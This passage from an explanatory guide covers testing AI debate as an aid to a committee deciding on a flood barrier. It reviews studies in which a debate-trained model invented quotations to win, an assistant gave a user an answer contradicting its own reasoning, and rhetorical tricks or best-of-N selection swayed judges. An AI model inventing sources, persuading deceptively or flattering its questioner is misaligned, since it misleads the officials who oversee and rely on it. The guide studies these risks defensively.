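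An official would want to compare a finished commercial assistant instructed to win with the same assistant after debate training, using the same questions and judges. None of these experiments does that. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics questions and started from a model that had learned from examples but wasn't a finished product. Arnesen and colleagues compared a model before and after training, but the model was small and argued about short stories. If their judge's gain of four percentage points were typical, a committee would lose something by using untrained debaters, but perhaps not much. A capable current assistant may have less to learn about arguing than a small model did in 2024, or it may have stronger habits to unlearn.

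### What assistant training may do better

Developers also train assistants to be truthful, which can make a debate worse but help the person who reads it. Carro and colleagues guarded against debaters drifting towards a shared position, which is a problem in an experiment on debate. But the same drift can be useful to a committee. If two rival assistants start on opposite sides and both end up doubting the flood forecasts, they may have found the answer.

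Training only to persuade can remove this protection. Bob, for example, learned to invent quotations because they worked on a weak judge. An assistant without that practice may still invent a source by mistake, but it hasn't learned from rewards that inventing sources wins debates. A skilled persuader is therefore a greater risk to the committee than to a panel of hydrologists.

A concession can be useful evidence too, if the assistant concedes mainly when it is wrong. The rates in Bertalanič and Fortuna's table show how much this varies between models. If a model starts out right on half of all arithmetic questions, then when Qwen switches between a right and a wrong answer after reading the other answers, it switches to the right one 73 per cent of the time (18.8 out of 18.8 + 6.9). The figure is 42 per cent for Llama and 13 per cent for Ministral. Qwen's new answer is therefore more likely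 to be right than its old one, while the opposite is true of Ministral. These rates come from small models in large teams, and a committee would need the equivalent figures for its own assistants before it could treat their concessions as evidence.

A debater that never concedes poses a different problem. After training, Bob attacked nearly every solution, so the judge could no longer tell good solutions from bad ones by whether he objected, and had to consider how strong his objections were. If he complained only about ambiguous wording, that might suggest he had found nothing worse. Kenton and colleagues' judge could often work this out because it could follow the mathematics. Members who can't tell a minor objection from a fatal one would get more from a critic that sometimes admits it has no fatal objection.

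The traffic-light conversation shows that an ordinary assistant's honesty is far from secure. DeepSeek had the correct explanation in its reasoning but still gave the user the wrong one. Truthfulness training seems to make assistants reluctant to start a falsehood but less reliable at resisting one that somebody else keeps repeating, as an opponent in a debate may do.

Instructing B to win may stop it from giving way to a bad argument, but it also asks B to resist a good one. Because Carro and colleagues banned concessions, one copy of Claude defended a false statement to the end. How much this matters depends on what the committee members can check. If B claims that a third great flood appears in the tide-gauge record, a clerk can open the record, and a combative B will lose the point. If B misstates the result of a sediment model that nobody on the committee can run, and A doesn't catch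 it, the members are protected only by B's truthfulness, after telling B that winning comes first.

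## Testing a staged debate and repairing what can be repaired

The committee can't change the weights of assistants A and B, but its staff decide what to ask them, which sources to accept, who criticises the answers and how the members record their verdicts. Before the members judge a debate about the flood barrier, the staff should rehearse the whole procedure on questions whose answers they already know.

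There is little published advice on this. According to Helming and Marsh, many existing guidelines on AI in government tell users to check a chatbot's output but mention only factual mistakes and obvious bias as things to look for. Their own guidelines suggest more specific checks, though they come from an advocacy organisation, not a government. Irving and colleagues proposed several other measures for debate training that officials can also use with finished products.

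### Before the debate

#### 1. Ask each assistant alone

The staff open a fresh conversation with each assistant and ask whether to fund the barrier. They don't mention a debate, the chair's opinion or the other assistant. They save each reply with the date and model version. This step serves the premise that honest positions are easier to defend by letting each assistant choose its position before anyone assigns one.

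A single reply may not reveal a settled view. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, rewording the question changed the answer of at least one of four models for 155 of the 300 original questions. The staff could ask the same question five times in different words and treat a three-to-two split as no position. Helming and Marsh also recommend a swap test, which repeats a prompt with a different stated concern or audience. If an assistant supports the barrier when the prompt mentions flooded homes and opposes it when the prompt mentions the budget, it is probably adapting its answer to the questioner.

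All this takes an afternoon, but a steady answer can still be wrong, and agreement between A and B doesn't amount to two independent opinions. Helming and Marsh advise officials to treat similar chatbot answers as "shared influence" rather than consensus. When both assistants favour the barrier, the staff should skip the debate and go straight to the critic in step 6, because a debate would require ordering one assistant to argue against its own answer.

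The committee's engineers should also list the weaknesses they already know of in the barrier plan and seal the list until the debate is over. In Helming and Marsh's fictional transport department, an official similarly lists the stakeholders and trade-offs and sends the list to his manager before opening a chatbot.

#### 2. Ask who built, instructed and paid for each assistant

A short questionnaire goes to each vendor and to any company that supplies the software in between. It covers who wrote the system prompt, whether the staff may read it, who pays for the service, and whether any of these companies sells something the barrier would need. It also covers whether training rewarded the model for winning debates and, if so, what kind of judge decided them.

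This helps with the zero-sum premise, since two assistants with a common interest may both leave the same flaw unchallenged. It takes a few letters and perhaps some weeks of waiting. However, a vendor may not know about its model's biases, and the questionnaire can't give either assistant a reward for exposing the other.

#### 3. Require sources that a clerk can open

Each assistant must cite a document and page for every factual claim its recommendation depends on. Before the members read anything, a clerk checks each source and strikes out the claims it doesn't support. If each assistant makes 12 such claims and each claim takes 15 minutes to check, the clerk needs six hours. This gives the members evidence that neither assistant can invent, which debate needs if honest positions are to be easier to defend than dishonest ones.

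A debater can still present sound evidence in a misleading way. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI debaters accuse different suspects in short detective stories, using only facts from the story. In most versions, one side also used a rhetorical trick: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies or an appeal to first impressions. The right side used the tricks as often as the wrong one. Each of 369 people judged one debate, and the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2).

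The study was too small to show which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary speeches may do less harm. Still, a word limit and a ban on unexplained technical terms would have no downside for the committee and would restrict two of the four tricks.

### During the debate

#### 4. Fix the claims in advance

Before the first speech, each assistant submits its recommendation and its two or three decisive claims, meaning those without which it would change the recommendation. A's decisive claims might be that a four-metre flood has a 2 per cent chance each year and that the gates would close in time. An assistant may later withdraw a decisive claim but may not replace it.

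This step also supports the premise about honest positions, because lying is harder when the liar can't change the story. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, making the liar commit to a digit also reduced the effect of speaking order. When the judge saw six pixels and the liar didn't have to commit, the honest side won 67.4 per cent of the time if it moved first and 81.5 per cent if it moved second. With commitment, it won 87.4 and 90.4 per cent of the time.

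The drawback of holding the claims fixed is that an assistant can't improve its case as it learns from the other. A committee wants advice more than a winner, so it should record a withdrawn claim as a finding, not a defeat. Holding the claims fixed also doesn't help if one of them is false and neither assistant attacks it.

#### 5. Swap the speaking order

Optimal play by both sides is informative only if the rules don't favour one of them, and speaking order can favour either the first or the last speaker. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, turn-by-turn debates favoured the second speaker, who could answer the first and had the last word. In the group discussions of *When Order Matters*, a strong agent had 21 percentage points more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last. The staff therefore can't correct for order with a fixed handicap.

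The committee can run the debate twice, with A opening one and B the other, but this doubles the members' reading. Carro and colleagues used a method that requires less reading. Their debaters wrote each round at the same time and saw only the earlier rounds, so the experimenters could show the same speeches in either order. The committee's staff could print two versions and give each to half of the members. This doesn't work when the assistants take turns, because the second speech then answers the first. Neither method corrects for one assistant being better at arguing.

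#### 6. Bring in a separate critic

A third system, or an engineer from outside the project, reads the two recommendations and their decisive claims and looks for errors. This critic doesn't argue for either side and is free to report finding no errors. The check partly makes up for two missing premises, because the critic looks for flaws that A and B may be too weak to find or may have reasons to ignore.

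Irving and colleagues describe a variant of debate in which a different agent speaks at each step, so a late speaker has no reason to defend an early speaker's lie or mistake. The committee can get some of this benefit by starting a new conversation with the critic for each claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends that critics offer checks that could prove a claim false and state which premise would change the verdict. For example, "Compare the 1987 reading with the harbour log" is more useful to a committee than "the flood data may be unreliable".

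An AI critic is cheap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one critique and a verdict on a logic puzzle cost about $0.13 with Gemini models and $0.76 with Claude models, compared with $0.49 and $1.55 for a full debate. But a third language model may miss the same errors as the first two, so there is reason to pay for the engineer as well.

#### 7. Record each member's view after every statement

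After each statement, every member privately writes down how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the barrier is worth funding. Irving and colleagues suggested asking for the judge's opinion during a debate to see whether it settles. They say debate isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end.

A member who writes 50, 65, 58, 62, 60, 60 has settled. Another who writes 50, 75, 35, 70, 30, 72 agrees with whoever spoke last, and one more speech would probably reverse the verdict. The numbers show whether the debate has gone on long enough, as the 2018 game assumes it has, but not whether a member who has settled is right. Writing them takes each member a minute per statement.

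### A rehearsal on questions with known answers

These seven steps may make a debate fairer without making the members' verdicts more accurate. To check whether the verdicts improve, the staff need questions like the one about the flood barrier but with undisputed answers, such as whether an earlier dredging scheme met its target or which of two surge forecasts proved correct. The answers should come from unpublished audits or from events after the assistants' training, because otherwise the assistants may remember them.

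In half of the cases, the staff plant an error by making one change that overturns a sound recommendation. They might use readings from the wrong tide gauge, leave out a pumping station, reverse a sign in the sediment calculation or cite a report that doesn't exist. Two engineers confirm that the change is decisive and keep the answer key. The staff put the error either in one assistant's recommendation, to see whether the other exposes it, or in a document that both assistants receive, to see whether either notices.

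Officials then answer the questions under three conditions:

- alone, with the documents
- with one assistant, which gives its own answer and explains it
- with a debate that follows the seven steps

Each official should work under all three conditions, on different questions, so that the best judges don't end up in one group. Carro and colleagues showed each participant only one debate, because one debate can affect how someone judges the next, but a committee with a dozen staff has too few people for that. The staff should also score the single assistant's own answers, which takes no extra work. If these are right more often than the officials who read a debate, the committee needs some other reason to use debate.

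#### How many questions the test needs

Suppose each condition has 60 questions, and officials are right on 70 per cent after a debate and 60 per cent with a single adviser. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n* is the number of questions in each condition, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is roughly

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

The square root is 0.087, so the interval runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points. Debate might be much better than a single adviser, or slightly worse.

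The next table gives the interval for larger tests with the same results. Its last column gives each test's power, the chance of a statistically significant result if the true shares are 70 and 60 per cent.

| Questions in each condition | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −7 to +27 | 21% |
| 100 | −3 to +23 | 32% |
| 200 | +1 to +19 | 56% |
| 350 | +3 to +17 | 80% |

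Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, which here takes about 350 questions in each condition and 1,050 answers in all. At 15 minutes an answer, that is more than 260 hours of officials' time. The computing would cost far less, about $540 for 350 debates even at $1.55 each.

The test needs fewer questions if every condition uses the same ones, with different officials answering them in each, because hard questions then lower all the scores together and distort the comparison less. If officials answer 20 per cent of the questions correctly only with debate and 10 per cent correctly only with the single adviser, with the same result on the rest, about 235 questions are enough. Several ministries could also share one test.

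A difference of this size is realistic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate and 60.0 per cent after a session with a single AI adviser, a statistically significant difference. A smaller benefit would be much harder to detect. Elasky and colleagues used almost 1,000 programming problems for each pair of models, but for the two pairs that debate didn't help, they could rule out only gains above three to five points.

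The staff should compare the conditions with each other instead of checking which one improved on its starting point. Carro and colleagues found a significant improvement after debate, to 57.6 per cent, and none after consultancy, which ended at 48.8 per cent. Their percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people. With groups of that size, the interval for the difference between the final scores runs from about −6 to +24 points, so the final scores alone don't establish that debate did better.

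#### What a small test can show

A test with only 20 planted errors can still be useful, though it is better for rejecting a bad debate set-up than for approving a good one. If the debates expose eight of the errors, the true rate of exposure is very unlikely to be above 64 per cent, which may be reason enough for a committee to abandon the set-up. If they expose all 20, the staff still can't conclude that the method is safe, because a procedure that misses 14 per cent of errors would get a perfect score about 5 per cent of the time.

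The rehearsal also gives the members practice. Irving and colleagues suggest that people may learn to judge debates better, and that the better judges could be identified and given more weight. Elected members have equal votes, so a committee can hardly give some of them more weight, but it could ask the staff who scored best to hear the debate first and report their view. Even a large and successful rehearsal gives little evidence about the parts of the decision that have no answer key.

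### Does the critic know more than the members?

In earlier experiments, criticism helped only when the critic judged answers better than the unaided judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. The staff can test both conditions with 40 recommendations, 20 of them with planted errors. Officials first mark each recommendation as sound or unsound without help, and the critic does the same.

A critic can endorse a wrong solution or object to a right one, and it may be good at avoiding only one of these mistakes. Judging by the tallies of Elasky and colleagues, their critics endorsed between 22 and 53 per cent of the wrong solutions but objected to only 1 to 16 per cent of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.6 helped its judge considerably, even though it endorsed about half of the wrong solutions it saw.

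An objection from such a critic is therefore much stronger evidence than its silence. Suppose a third of recommendations are wrong, and the critic objects to 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. An objection then raises the chance that a recommendation is wrong from 33 to 86 per cent. If the critic doesn't object, the chance falls only to 17 per cent, so members shouldn't take "the critic raised no concerns" to mean that the recommendation is right.

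The officials in this test should be the people who will judge the real debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced one pair's judge with a model as large as the debaters, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because the new judge needed less help. A committee with its own hydrologists might gain as little from debate.

The staff also need to see what officials do with an objection. They can count how often someone opens the cited document before accepting or rejecting the point. In one of Elasky and colleagues' logic puzzles, the critic worked out the correct answer but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its mistake. A judge could settle this in seconds by looking at the grid, but would have to guess from the two speeches alone.

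Telling officials to be more suspicious may not help. In their original prompt, Elasky and colleagues told the judge to distrust a proposer's defence of its own work and to trace the program independently. When they removed these instructions and no critic was present, the smaller judge scored about eight points higher on their accuracy measure. People may react differently, but the staff should rehearse with the same instructions the members will receive.

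### Signs that a debate is failing

Some failures show up only in a rehearsal, but the staff can look for four others in the transcript and records of the real debate.

| Sign | How the staff can spot it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early agreement | An assistant drops a decisive claim although the other has offered no new evidence | Restore the claim and send it to the critic |
| Objections that never reach a decisive claim | Nobody has challenged one or more of the claims from step 4 | Ask each assistant directly what would make that claim false |
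| Verdicts that follow the speaking order | Members' scores jump after each speech, or the two halves of the committee disagree | Set the verdict aside and keep only the facts the clerk has checked |
| Silence about a known flaw | A weakness on the engineers' sealed list appears nowhere in the debate | Tell the members, and don't treat silence on other points as reassurance |

A concession can also be justified, so the staff should look for evidence just before it and compare the assistant's new position with the answer it gave alone in step 1.

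Order effects are hard to detect in one debate. Suppose five of the six members who read A first side with A, but only two of the six who read B first do. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. The rehearsal contains far more verdicts, so the staff should measure the effect there.

The sealed list also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both the engineers and the debate missed. Suppose the engineers listed eight weaknesses and the debate raised six, four of which were on the list. The debate found half of the listed weaknesses. If it also found half of all weaknesses, there are 12 in total. The engineers and the debate found ten between them, so two are still unknown. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the two searches are independent.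 Engineers and assistants who read the same reports probably find the same easy flaws, so the real total is likely to be higher.

### Whether to use debaters that are trained to win

None of these steps changes how the assistants learned to argue, so a committee might look for a system that has been through debate training, or use best-of-N to pick the most convincing of many speeches. Both would bring the debaters closer to optimal play, but they would also optimise the speeches to convince a judge. In a consultation, the judge is the official who needs the advice.

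Selection alone can make a rare misleading argument common. Suppose one in 20 speeches for a bad proposal contains a misleading argument that the judge model always prefers and the members wouldn't catch. An assistant that writes one speech uses it 5 per cent of the time. If it writes 16 and submits the one the judge model prefers, this rises to 56 per cent, and with 50 it rises to 92 per cent. Selection also makes the honest side's best arguments more common, so it can still help the truth on balance, but the committee would need a rehearsal to find out.

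Liu and colleagues applied a mild version of this when they screened their debates with AI judges. They didn't test unscreened debates for comparison, so we don't know how much the screening contributed. But their result shows that arguments chosen for their effect on AI judges can also mislead human judges.

The committee can measure this risk by comparing how often an assistant wins when it is right with how often it wins when it is wrong. If it wins 80 per cent of debates when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong, a win raises the chance that its side is right from 50 to 73 per cent. If the second figure is 70 per cent, a win raises that chance only to 53 per cent, and the members mostly learn that the assistant argues well. Irving and colleagues mention a similar warning sign in training, where a debater that has learned to manipulate people might suddenly start winning whenever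 it speaks first.

If debate training has made a system's answers more accurate, it is safest as the committee's only adviser, with no debate. It could also serve as the critic, because the clerk can check each objection. It is riskiest as an advocate before members who can't check what it says. Špecián suggests special training for machine advisers, and a parliament that commissioned such training could reward answers and criticisms that hold up when checked instead of speeches that win votes.

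Best-of-N selection can follow the same principle. If the staff generate 20 critiques, they can keep the one that identifies the most errors the clerk could confirm, even if another is more persuasive. They should also keep the members' scores and verdicts away from the vendors, because a vendor that trained its assistant on those records would be teaching it what persuades this committee.
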